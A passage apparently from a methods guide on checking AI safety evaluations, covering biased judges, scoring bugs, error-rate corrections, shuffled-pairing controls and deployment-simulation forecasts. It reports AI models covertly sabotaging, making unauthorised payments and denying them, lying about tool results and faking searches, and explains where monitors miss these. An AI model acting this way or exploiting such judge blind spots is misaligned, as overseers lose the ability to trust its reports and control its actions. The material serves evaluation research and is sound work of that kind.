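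With strict instructions, Qwen2.5 called a tie in 67 of 204 comparisons where one answer was worse, but with neutral instructions it did so in only 1. A judge that always answered "tie" would pass the null test perfectly, but it would also rate a dangerous model as safe as a careful one.

In a later run on the same 102 items, gpt-oss-120b with neutral instructions had two false preferences, or about 2%. The upper confidence limit was 6.0%, above the 5% that Usami and colleagues allowed, so they did not certify the judge. They point out that the result is not evidence of a true rate above 5%.

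The result also depends on what the judge compares. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B correctly called a tie for all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts. When both answers were empty or contained only spaces, it chose one of them in all 80 trials. Pooling the 120 trials gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which is far too high for ordinary text and too low for blank answers. Blank answers occur in safety tests, for instance when a provider's filter blocks both models' answers.

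Llama also failed when two answers met the same requirements in different words. It never called a tie, and in 58 of 60 pairs it chose the answer in the same position after the researchers swapped the two. Passing the test with exact copies doesn't show that a judge will ignore irrelevant differences. For example, a bias towards apologies can't appear when both answers contain the same apology, so testers also need altered copies.

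A judge can also pass overall but do poorly in one category. On 485 further items, another judge had no false preferences and, with strict instructions, chose the better answer 79.7% of the time, but only 37.7% of the time on the items about following precise instructions.

### Problems that never reached the score

A judge can notice a problem without affecting the score. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed assistant that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check found no failures in 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same set.

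The judge scored each conversation on whether the assistant understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It had no category for safety or for keeping track of an order. In one scenario, a customer with a full basket mentions a dairy allergy and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. The assistant should check the basket for dairy first. The judge recorded problems in this scenario under "brand voice".

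The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the basket or with confirming an order, and in 113 of those cases the judge lowered the score for brand voice. None of the notes caused a failure, because the program that decided whether a conversation passed never read the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

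Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword, so the 114 is approximate, and some of the notes may be false alarms. But the failure count would have been zero whatever the judge wrote, so a better judge would not have fixed the error. The error made the results look safer, and a positive control like the scripted payer would have exposed it.

### Detectors that measured something else

In 2026, a team studying *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own goal while appearing to comply, found two scoring errors by reading transcripts. The team mainly measured how much more often a model acted covertly when told it was in real use than when told it was being evaluated. The largest difference in the project was 40 percentage points, for OpenAI's o1.

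This result came from a bug. The model had to write a ranking to a file that initially contained an empty list. On the first turn, when the model had only read some files, the scoring program recorded a covert violation because the required items were missing. A single violation flagged the whole run, even if the model later did everything correctly. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives. Once the team corrected them, o1's difference fell to zero.

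The second error was to overlook open responses. In one scenario, a model learns that its developers are about to deploy a harmful successor alongside it. The detector counted only secret sabotage, which it found in 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's 60 runs. In the other 88%, Opus objected openly by flagging the plan in its report. The 12% was a correct measure of covert action, but the team had been using it to judge whether models responded to the harm at all, so Opus looked mostly indifferent although it had responded every time. The team also nearly dropped another model, MiniMax-M3, because it seemed never to act. It had responded in 79% of its runs in this scenario, almost always openly.

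Both errors made models look worse than they were, the first by recording misconduct that had not happened and the second by missing good conduct. The second kind of error could just as easily make a model look better. For example, a detector that searches for *concealed* payments would pass an agent that paid the supplier without approval and said so in its report.

The team replaced the detector with a classifier that distinguishes covert responses, open responses and no response. It matched one person's labels on all 35 transcripts held back for checking. Finding no errors in 35 transcripts is encouraging but still compatible with an error rate of about 8%.

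A judge's instructions can cause scoring errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip together, one of them with instructions naming the wrong destination. A judge checked each output against six facts and flagged any statement that contradicted them, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's error. When the agents could read each other's messages, the share of facts flagged rose from 28.9% to 55.4%, apparently because the false information was spreading.

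The judge also flagged an agent that was only reporting another agent's error, writing in effect, "the booking agent says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel the outputs, separating errors an agent asserted from errors it attributed to someone else. The share of facts on which agents asserted an error changed by −2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −4.6 to +0.4. Of 50 outputs from teammates who had received the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent and one gave the correct destination.

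This error made the hallucination count too high, and Rodrigues has withdrawn the earlier claim that shared messages spread false beliefs. The new result is tentative because no person has yet checked the labels and only ten trials had full message sharing. In later trials with two judges, the change was −5.1 points when both had to agree that an agent had asserted an error, and +1.6 points when one was enough. Shared messages could therefore still spread false beliefs to a small extent.

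The mistake was especially harmful because sharing messages gives agents more errors to report. If the judge had wrongly flagged the same share of facts in both conditions, the comparison would have been much less misleading.

### Correcting the unsafe rate

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. For a judge that detects unsafe runs, it uses two measures:

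- *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe runs that the judge labels unsafe
- *specificity* is the share of safe runs that the judge labels safe

Let *π* be the true unsafe rate, *p* the observed rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Unsafe labels come from unsafe runs that the judge catches and safe runs that it wrongly flags:

*p* = *Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *π*)

Collecting the terms in *π* gives:

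*p* = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)*π* + 1 − *Sp*

Solving for *π* gives the correction:

*π* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 5% of the payment runs unsafe, with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99. The corrected rate is (0.05 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.40 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.04/0.39, or 10.3%. In 200 runs, that is about 20.5 unauthorised payments. The judge correctly flags 8.2 of them and wrongly flags 1.8 safe runs, which gives the 10 unsafe labels. The correction lowers the agent's safety score from 95% to 89.7%.

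The formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also states. A judge that flags 5% of runs at random has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.95, so the denominator is zero. The formula also leaves out runs that the judge refused to label.

When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If the specificity in this example were 0.96 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate would be 2.8%. At 0.95 it would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every unsafe label. Testers therefore need many labelled safe transcripts as well as unsafe ones.

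The correction also adds uncertainty, because testers have to estimate the judge's accuracy. If they measured it on 50 unsafe and 100 safe transcripts, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% interval of 0% to about 21% for the corrected rate. The uncorrected interval, from about 2% to 9%, is narrower but doesn't contain the corrected estimate of 10.3%.

Readers often lack the information to make this correction themselves. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban selected the papers by topic and prominence, so the share may not hold for the whole field. Raters can also agree without being accurate; for example, two judges that both favour apologies will often make the same errors.

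### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge is as accurate on the test transcripts as on those used to measure its accuracy. Testers often can't check this directly. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on 164 labelled pairs of points from scientific reviews, then used the results to correct a set of 65,704 pairs. The paper lists as an assumption that accuracy is constant across the full set.

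This assumption fails if the labelled transcripts are easier to judge than the ones in the test. Suppose the testers measure sensitivity with obvious scripted payments, and the judge catches 80% of them. If it catches only 40% of the agent's real unauthorised payments, the formula gives 0.04/0.79, or 5.1%, which is half the true rate. Lee and colleagues show that labelled transcripts don't need to contain the same share of unsafe runs as the test, so testers can include more of them. But both the safe and unsafe runs have to be as hard to recognise as those in the test.

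Comparisons are even more prone to error, because the judge's accuracy may differ between the systems or conditions. Suppose a blunt agent and an apologetic one both make unauthorised payments in 10.3% of runs. The judge detects 40% of the blunt agent's payments but only 10% of the apologetic agent's, with a specificity of 0.99 for both. The observed rates are 5.0% and 1.9%. If the testers correct for the judge's errors but assume a sensitivity of 0.40 for both agents, they get 10.3% and 2.4%. The correction widens the gap from 3.1 points to 7.9, even though the true rates are equal.

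Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why this happens. When both systems share one set of accuracy figures, the correction divides any mismatch by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, so a poor judge magnifies the error. In Fiedler's test with two models that answered biology questions, one judge's *Se* + *Sp* − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In a biology comparison with shared accuracy figures, the corrected difference had the wrong sign, and its confidence interval did not reveal the error.

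Rodrigues's trip-planning experiment shows how large the error can be. If the new labels are correct, a judge that flagged every mention of an error would have a specificity for asserted errors of about 83% when agents can't read each other's messages, but only 59% when they can. Applying the 83% to both conditions would give a corrected rate of asserted errors of 36.5% with shared messages, compared with 10.4% under the new labels.

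If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the judge's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction could recover the true rate from the zero failures in their 100 conversations. This is right for their check, which could barely detect the defects. A zero from a better judge still puts an upper limit on the true rate. For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.40 flags none of 200 runs, the true unsafe rate is probably below 3.7%.

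The safest approach is to have people label a random sample of runs from each condition, including runs the judge called safe, and to calculate the judge's accuracy separately for each condition. Fiedler recommends reporting *Se* + *Sp* − 1 for each system, and warns that failing to find a difference between systems doesn't prove there is none. Sampling every condition takes more labelling, which reduces the savings from using a judge.

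Using the human labels directly can even be better. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbots' answers. With the same number of human labels, none of the judges gave a more precise corrected estimate than the labels alone. In the payment example, even if the judge could score an unlimited number of runs, the corrected rate would have about 2.4 times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone.

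## Shuffled pairings

Testers can check one property of a judge without human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. A judge that reads a request and a response should base its label on how the two fit together. To check this, testers can pair each response with a different request and have the judge label the new pairs. If the score barely changes, the original score may have little to do with how the system handled each request.

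A *shuffled pairing* is a negative control that matches requests with responses at random. The testers keep all the requests and responses and change only which response goes with which request, so the requests are as dangerous as before and the responses as polite.

### Three operations

People use "shuffling" for at least three operations, and each tests a different claim.

| Operation | What it breaks | What it keeps | Claim it tests |
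|---|---|---|---|
| Match responses to other requests | The link between a request and the system's response to it | All requests and all responses | The judge's labels depend on how the system responded to each request |
| Swap condition labels within a pair | The link between a result and the condition that produced it | Both results for each scenario | The condition affected the results |
| Match outputs to other histories or evidence | The link between an output and the record it should depend on | All outputs and all records | Outputs agree with their own records more than with other records |

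Suppose testers run 200 payment scenarios, once with a polite supplier and once with a threatening one. They then swap the condition labels on the two runs for some of the scenarios. The transcripts stay the same, so the judge doesn't have to reread them. To check the agent's reports against the evidence, they pair the closing message from each run with the bank log from another run. These combinations are new, so the judge has to score them.

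Changing the order of the answer options is a different control, because every response stays with its own question.

### The permutation test

One shuffle can give an unusual result by luck, so testers repeat it many times:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the share of pairs that the judge labels safe, and calculate it for the real pairing.
2. Rearrange the items at random and calculate the statistic again.
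3. Repeat step 2 until there are *B* shuffles.
4. Count the shuffles with a result at least as extreme as the real one, and call this number *b*.
5. Calculate *p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *B*).

The two ones in the formula count the real arrangement, which is also one of the possible arrangements. If testers run 999 shuffles and none matches the real result, the formula gives *p* = 0.001. Without the ones, it would give *p* = 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

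For 200 request–response pairs, judging each of 999 shuffles separately would take almost 200,000 judgements. If the judge instead reads every response with every request once, it makes only 40,000 judgements, and the result of each shuffle can be looked up from those.

Comparing the real result with a single shuffle can lead to a different conclusion than comparing it with many. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) examined whether a judge model could tell which steps in a simulated household task had affected the outcome. The judge's scores correlated only weakly with a reference obtained by replaying the tasks with different actions (a median of 0.114 over 32 runs), but a test with 10,000 shuffles gave an adjusted *p* of 0.0024. For the same judge, the median improvement over one saved shuffle was 0.026, with a *p* of 0.390. The two tests also used different statistics, so the number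 of shuffles isn't the only reason for the discrepancy.

### Swapping labels in a few pairs

When shuffling condition labels, testers can often list every arrangement instead of drawing arrangements at random. Each pair can be labelled in two ways, so *n* pairs have 2*ⁿ* arrangements. The list already includes the real arrangement, so *p* is the share of arrangements that give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

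Five pairs have 32 arrangements. The strongest possible result is for all five to favour the same condition. Only that arrangement and its mirror image are so extreme, so the smallest two-sided *p* is 2/32, or 0.0625. A two-sided test on five pairs can therefore never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Ten pairs have 1,024 arrangements, and the smallest two-sided *p* is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

Only pairs with two different results affect these numbers, because swapping the labels on two runs with the same result changes nothing. Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised payment to the threatening supplier in five of the 200 scenarios and never pays the polite one. The two-sided *p* is 0.0625, and the other 195 pairs have no effect on it. A sixth such scenario would lower it to 0.031. For the reworded email that changed nine results from safe to unsafe and seven from unsafe to safe, *p* is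 about 0.80.

Swapping labels is justified only if either label could equally well have gone to either run. This condition fails if the harness is updated between the polite runs and the threatening ones. Testers can prevent this problem by tossing a coin for each scenario to decide which version runs first, and by running the two versions close together.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether two language models write more similar programs when they get a theory as structured instructions instead of connected prose. In each of 16 pairs of slots, one slot received the instructions and the other the prose. A public random number that did not yet exist when Panossian sealed the analysis plan decided which was which. The significance test used all 65,536 possible assignments. In the first stage of the study, none of ten tests gave a one-sided *p*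 below 0.059. One measure moved in the second stage, but neither stage met the criteria set in advance.

Such a test can reject only the hypothesis that the format made no difference in any slot. Panossian notes that rejecting it would not support conclusions about future models or other prompts. The same applies to a safety test with a fixed set of scenarios.

### 95% safe with the right requests and 93% with the wrong ones

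Suppose testers send 200 dangerous requests to a chat model, and the judge labels 190 of the responses safe, or 95%. They then match the responses to other requests 999 times. On average the judge labels 186 of the 200 pairs in each shuffle safe, or 93%, and in 59 of the shuffles it labels at least 190 safe. This gives *p* = (1 + 59)/(1 + 999) = 0.06.

It would be natural to conclude that the judge is useless, but there are other explanations:

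- The model may give nearly every request the same stock refusal. "I can't help with that" is a safe response to any dangerous request, so moving it to another one makes no difference. In this case the 95% is correct.
- The judge may be insensitive. If it approves of anything polite, it will pass matched and mismatched pairs alike, and the 95% is worthless.
- The mismatched replies may really be harmless. Instructions for picking a lock don't help someone who asked how to forge a prescription. If the testers asked the judge whether each response helps with the request, "safe" is the correct label for that pair. The 93% is then accurate but provides no evidence about the 95%.

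A judge that ignored the requests and always gave the same text the same label would label exactly 190 pairs safe in every shuffle. An average of 186 means that the judge's labels sometimes depend on the request, or that they vary when it scores the same pair again. Testers can measure the second effect by having the judge score the real pairs several times.

Some further tests can separate the explanations. The table shows what testers would expect to find if only one of them were true.

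| Further test | Stock refusals | Insensitive judge | Harmless mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group near-identical replies | A few groups contain most replies | No particular pattern | Most replies differ |
| Show the judge known harmful replies with their own requests | It labels most unsafe | It labels most safe | It labels most unsafe |
| Ask the judge whether each reply is about the request, then shuffle | "Yes" stays about as common | "Yes" stays about as common | "Yes" becomes much rarer |

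The known harmful replies are a positive control. They matter most because they are the only direct test of whether the judge can detect harm. If the judge marks 40 of 50 such replies as safe, the testers need a better judge, regardless of the results from the shuffled pairings.

The explanations can also be true at the same time. Suppose 160 of the 200 responses are the same refusal. The judge could label all of those correctly but be unreliable on the other 40, where its labels matter most. Repeating the shuffle on those 40 alone would be more informative. The testers would also need to send the model harmless requests to find out whether it refuses everything.

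### Evidence from the wrong problem

Shuffling sometimes gives a very clear result. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) built PriceCheck, a system that decides whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem is reliable enough to give to a user. In one of its checks, a model receives the problem and the proposed answer and writes reasoning that leads to that answer. A second model then tries to recover the answer from the reasoning. The check makes three attempts, and its most lenient version accepts the proposed answer if at least one recovered answer matches.

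For one of the five answering models, the check accepted 75.7% of the recovered answers. The researchers then shuffled the recovered answers among the problems 1,000 times. The check accepted 0.97% of these shuffled pairings on average, and never more than 3.4%. The original matches were therefore specific to each problem and not the result of, say, a few common answers recurring across problems.

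However, a large drop doesn't show that the evidence is independent. The first model has seen the proposed answer, so it could include that answer in its reasoning for the second model to copy. Shuffling would remove these matches just as thoroughly, because they would also be specific to the problem. A recovered answer matched 70.1% of correct proposals but only 10.8% of wrong ones, which is better evidence against copying.

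The same applies to an agent's account of its own actions. If the payment agent's closing message names the supplier and the amount, it will match its own run's bank log far better than another run's, even if the agent says that no payment went out and the log shows one. A shuffle can show that the message is about that run, but not that the agent reported honestly.

### Shuffling scores in a web-safety study

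*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) also uses shuffled pairings but, unlike PriceCheck, is about safety. Its benchmark, SafeWebWorld, gives a model a user's goal, a security policy, a web page and a proposed action. The model predicts what the action would do and decides whether to execute it, ask the user first, or block it.

The researchers trained two models, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama, and each model scored the three decisions. A simple formula with 21 coefficients turned the six scores into one decision. To test whether the formula depended on having both models' scores for the same example, the researchers shuffled one model's scores across examples.

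The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of "execute", "ask" and "block" cases that the formula got right. In the first of three training runs, shuffling the pairings across all examples lowered it from 94.59% to 74.38%, and shuffling only among examples from the same source lowered it to 75.38%. The drops in the other two runs were between 16.6 and 18.9 points.

Other results in the study show that combining the two models is less valuable than this could suggest. Averaged over the three runs, Llama's recalibrated scores alone reached 91.8% on the same examples, and adding Qwen raised this to only 93.0%. Qwen's scores alone reached 74.0%, almost exactly the average across all examples after the shuffle. The obvious explanation is that the shuffle made Llama's scores useless and left Qwen's intact.

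To find out how much a second source of information adds, testers should remove it and refit the formula. Shuffling it is a different test, because the formula still gives the scores the same weight even though they are now wrong. Hu and colleagues rightly describe the drop as consistent with dependence on the correct pairing, and say that it doesn't rule out shortcuts.

### Pairs that a shuffle leaves intact

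A shuffle can also disrupt less than it seems to. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of six agents answering questions together. In each group, two agents received useful evidence and four received irrelevant text. Each agent kept a record of how helpful it had found every agent, including itself. As a control, the researchers reassigned each agent's records of its five peers to different peers.

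The shuffle reassigned every record about a peer, but a record about one of the two evidence holders could land on the other and so still point to an agent with useful evidence. Of the 144 records about evidence holders, 47 (32.6%) ended up with an evidence holder. The design made an overlap of roughly this size likely. The shuffle left alone the 24 records that evidence holders kept about themselves, and at most about a quarter of the other 120 could be expected to land on the second evidence holder.

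On average, this shuffling rule would leave about 48 of the 144 with an evidence holder.

Pairs that stay intact after shuffling normally make the shuffled result look more like the real one, so testers may underestimate how much the pairing matters. If a third of the pairs still work as well as before, the measured difference is only about two-thirds of the full one. The correction isn't always that simple. With one of Chu and colleagues' models, agents with shuffled records chose their peers no better than agents with no records, possibly because the misleading records cancelled out the benefit of the intact ones.

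A random rearrangement leaves one item in its original place on average, however many items there are. One unchanged pair is negligible among 200 but is a fifth of the data if there are only five. Duplicates are a bigger problem in safety tests. If 160 of 200 responses are the same refusal, about 64% of the requests will be paired with exactly the same text as before. Testers should therefore count how many pairs changed.

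### A baseline above chance

The acceptance rate after shuffling can be much higher than a naive guess would suggest. When Lee and colleagues applied their mathematics check to multiple-choice questions, it accepted 41.4% of answers with the correct pairing and 23.4% after re-pairing. There are only a few letters to choose from, so many recovered answers matched by coincidence. Coincidence could therefore account for more than half of the original acceptance rate.

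Safety labels have the same problem when nearly all of them are "safe". Suppose a judge and a human rater each label 95% of transcripts safe. If testers shuffle one set of labels, the two will still agree on about 90.5% of transcripts (0.95² + 0.05²). An agreement of 92% is therefore only 1.5 points above the shuffled baseline, out of a possible 9.5. A chance-corrected measure of agreement divides the first figure by the second, which gives about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement.

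The baseline can also differ between conditions. To account for this in one control, Panossian shuffled each format's results 512 times within every pair of slots, then subtracted each format's shuffled average before comparing the formats. Testers comparing two chat models could do the same, since a model that relies on stock refusals will have a higher shuffled baseline than one that writes a new reply each time.

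### Shuffling within groups

Shuffling logs across dissimilar groups can make a judge look more thorough than it is. Suppose a judge checks whether the payment agent's closing messages agree with the bank logs. Half of the 200 runs involve euros and half involve yen, and the judge compares only the currency. With the correct logs, it finds every message consistent. After the logs are shuffled across all runs, it finds only about half of them consistent, and the testers may think it has checked the details. If they shuffle only among runs in the same currency, it again finds every message consistent, which shows that it isn't checking the details.

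In a *restricted shuffle*, testers rearrange items only within groups that share a feature, such as topic, language or length, so that the feature can't cause the difference. One example is swapping condition labels within a pair, where each scenario is its own group.

One model's results in SafeWebWorld show why the choice of groups matters. WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B correctly executed 598 of 600 permitted actions and wrongly executed only 2 of the 2,400 others. Shuffling its decisions across all 3,000 examples would raise the rate of wrongly executed actions from 0.08% to about 20%, so its decisions clearly depend on whether the action is permitted. But the model blocked almost all of the 2,400, including every case in which it should have asked the user. Shuffling its decisions among those 2,400 alone would change almost nothing, because it can't tell when to ask and when to block.

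Hu and colleagues' combined formula has a similar weakness. Shuffling within sources gave nearly the same result as shuffling across them, so differences between sources explain little of the drop, but differences between types of risk could still explain a lot of it. In one group of 160 examples about transactions and permissions, the formula got 97.87% of the "ask" cases right but only 8.77% of the "block" cases, for an average of 53.3%, barely better than guessing.

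The order of steps can mislead in the same way. Zhang points out that shuffling a judge's scores across the steps of a run assumes the scores are interchangeable, and that the type of action or the stage of the task could violate this assumption. If later steps happened to matter more, the scores of a judge that always scored later steps higher would correlate with the reference, even if the judge understood none of them.

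Restricting the shuffle to smaller groups allows fewer arrangements. Ten transcripts in five groups of two have only 32 arrangements, which brings back the limit on *p*. Shuffling only among responses with the same label is too restrictive, because the score cannot change.

### Matching several features at once

Sometimes there are too many irrelevant features to form useful groups. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* by having a program search for a suitable rearrangement. Their study is about how abilities pass between models, not safety. A student model learned from a teacher's choices between two everyday words, such as "jacket" and "tie", and got better at programming. The researchers wanted to know whether the improvement came from the teacher's choices on particular prompts or just from training on those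 words.

A plain shuffle of the teacher's first-or-second choices keeps the share of each but can change how often each word appears. The researchers therefore also built a *nuisance-matched* control, which had to meet three conditions:

- Every word appears exactly as often as in the teacher's answers.
- At each level of difficulty, the choices differ from those of the original, untrained model as often as the teacher's do.
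- The choices agree with the teacher's on half of the prompts.

When there are two options, shuffling should reverse half of the teacher's choices. If it reversed all of them, the student could still learn from the inverted pattern.

The student scored 51.22% on a programming test with the teacher's real choices, 46.19% with the plain shuffle and 45.88% with the matched shuffle. Word frequency therefore explained very little of the improvement. The researchers needed the matched shuffle to learn this, but it isn't always possible to build one, because there may be no arrangement that meets all the conditions.

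In other cases the choice of control reverses the conclusion. *What Would Falsify It* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examines whether models use a misleading hint again when they explain their answers. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the internal activity that predicted the hint very accurately, then altered the activity along it. This had a larger effect on the explanation stage than altering it along a random direction with matching geometry, so the finding would have looked sound with that control alone. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the hint labels and repeated the whole fitting procedure, altering the activity along the resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

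Testers should shuffle before they tune anything. Suppose they try 30 prompts for a judge and keep the one that agrees best with human labels. As the best of 30, that prompt will look good partly by luck. To measure how much luck contributes, they can shuffle the human labels many times, repeat the whole selection each time and record the best agreement. If they shuffle only after choosing the prompt, they will miss this effect.

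### When every transcript looks safe

Shuffling can only reveal differences among the transcripts that testers already have. Suppose the simulated bank rejects every transfer, so all 200 runs with the polite supplier and all 200 with the threatening one are scored as safe. Every shuffle then gives a difference of zero, the same as the real result, and *p* is 1. The testers might conclude that threats don't affect the agent, although it may have tried to pay every time.

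A judge that reads only closing messages causes the same problem if every message contains the claim that no payment went out. More shuffles or better-matched groups won't help, because the fault is present in every arrangement.

A positive control, such as a script that makes the payment and then denies it, would expose either fault without shuffling. If the judge labels the scripted runs unsafe, the testers can swap their bank logs with those from safe runs of the same scenarios and have the judge read all the runs again. The unsafe labels should move with the logs that contain payments. If they stay with the original messages, the judge is responding to something in the script's writing and may still miss a payment by the real agent.

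## Held-out reference conditions

A shuffled pairing or a scripted payment can expose a fault inside a test, but neither is evidence that the test resembles real use. The payment agent's mailbox, supplier, invoice and absent manager are all invented. The testers need evidence from outside the test to find out whether the 95% would hold with real invoices.

A *held-out reference condition* is data, usually from real use, that testers set aside while building and tuning a test and use only to check its result. Suppose the company puts the agent to work on real invoices in April, and an employee must approve every transfer. If the agent attempts unauthorised payments in about 5% of cases, as it did in the test, the company has some reason to trust the test. If it attempts them in 15%, the test made the agent look safer than it is.

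April's invoices can serve as a reference only if the testers didn't use them to develop the test. If they had rewritten the supplier's emails until the score matched April's, the match would prove nothing, and they would have to check the test against May's invoices.

The testers also have to score both sets in the same way. If the judge reads the bank log in the test but only the closing messages in April, a lower rate in April may just mean that the judge missed more unauthorised payments. Even if the scoring is the same, a judge that misses most unauthorised payments in both sets can make the test understate the risk while predicting April's measured rate perfectly.

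The reference also has to be close to the setting the claim is about. How a system handles invoices from regular suppliers is poor evidence of how it will handle invoices from strangers who threaten legal action. This is usually the hardest requirement to meet, because the company wants to know about next year's invoices and has only last month's.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

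OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe *deployment simulation*, a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
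3. Have a grader model label the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
4. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

The held-out reference comes in at step 4. The conversations in step 1 are also real, but they are the test material.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results, in about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. As with any replay, the user can't react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

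The error of a forecast *f* for a production rate *r* is the larger of *f*/*r* and *r*/*f*, so a forecast of twice the production rate and a forecast of half of it both have an error of 2. Each rate is calculated as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of flagged replies out of *N*, to avoid dividing by zero.

### One blinded forecast

Only the forecast for GPT-5.4 was blind. The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day.

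The other forecasts are retrospective. The paper's abstract mentions three earlier releases, but the results contain forecasts for only two, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.1 forecast used conversations from GPT-5. Retrospective forecasts are weaker evidence because researchers who already know how a model behaved can unintentionally choose a set-up that reproduces that behaviour.

Across all 60 forecasts (20 for each of three models), the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives a median error of 1.5. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others. A forecaster who knew only which ones are common would also get a high correlation.

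A more demanding test compares the simulation with a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not clearly better. It fitted the production data better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Some of that difference is inevitable, because a forecast of no change does well where little changed.

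The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These cover nine kinds of harmful content. Over the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts in 7. For the blinded forecast alone, the simulation was right in all 4 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 2.

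This comparison slightly favours the simulation, because three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses are ties for extremist content, where the prompts produced no unsafe answers from any model. More seriously, nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. In the other 14 cases, the simulation predicted 8 directions correctly and the Challenging Prompts 9.

The paper also reports two errors that the team corrected after seeing the results. The first was in its Challenging Prompts estimates for GPT-5.4, and correcting it weakened the simulation's advantage over them from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. The researchers say the corrected figure should not count as confirmation, because they already knew the outcome. The second was recording GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. This had favoured the simulation over the assumption of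 no change, and correcting it raised p from 0.20 to 0.66. Both corrections hurt the team's own method, and the team published the results from every stage, which is a good reason to take the remaining numbers seriously.

### Replaying a model's own conversations

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast was for a large fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

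An error like this could come from the old conversations, because people may have started to use ChatGPT differently, or from flaws in the simulation. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and its users were now the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance. This is a negative control. Let *F* be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, *R* the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own, and *P* the production rate. Then:

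*F*/*P* = (*F*/*R*) × (*R*/*P*)

*F*/*R* measures the effect of using old conversations, and *R*/*P* measures the effect of flaws in the simulation. The two effects can partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even when both are large. For GPT-5.4, flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without those flaws, the worst error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main flaw was generating replies with a different kind of software from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, but measuring how much the fix helps would require another blinded forecast.

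The replays look like real use to a model. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. The similarity between real and simulated conversations is almost guaranteed, though, because a simulated conversation is entirely real up to its last reply.

### Simulated tools

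Agent sessions are harder to replay because agents act on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the results of tool calls. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

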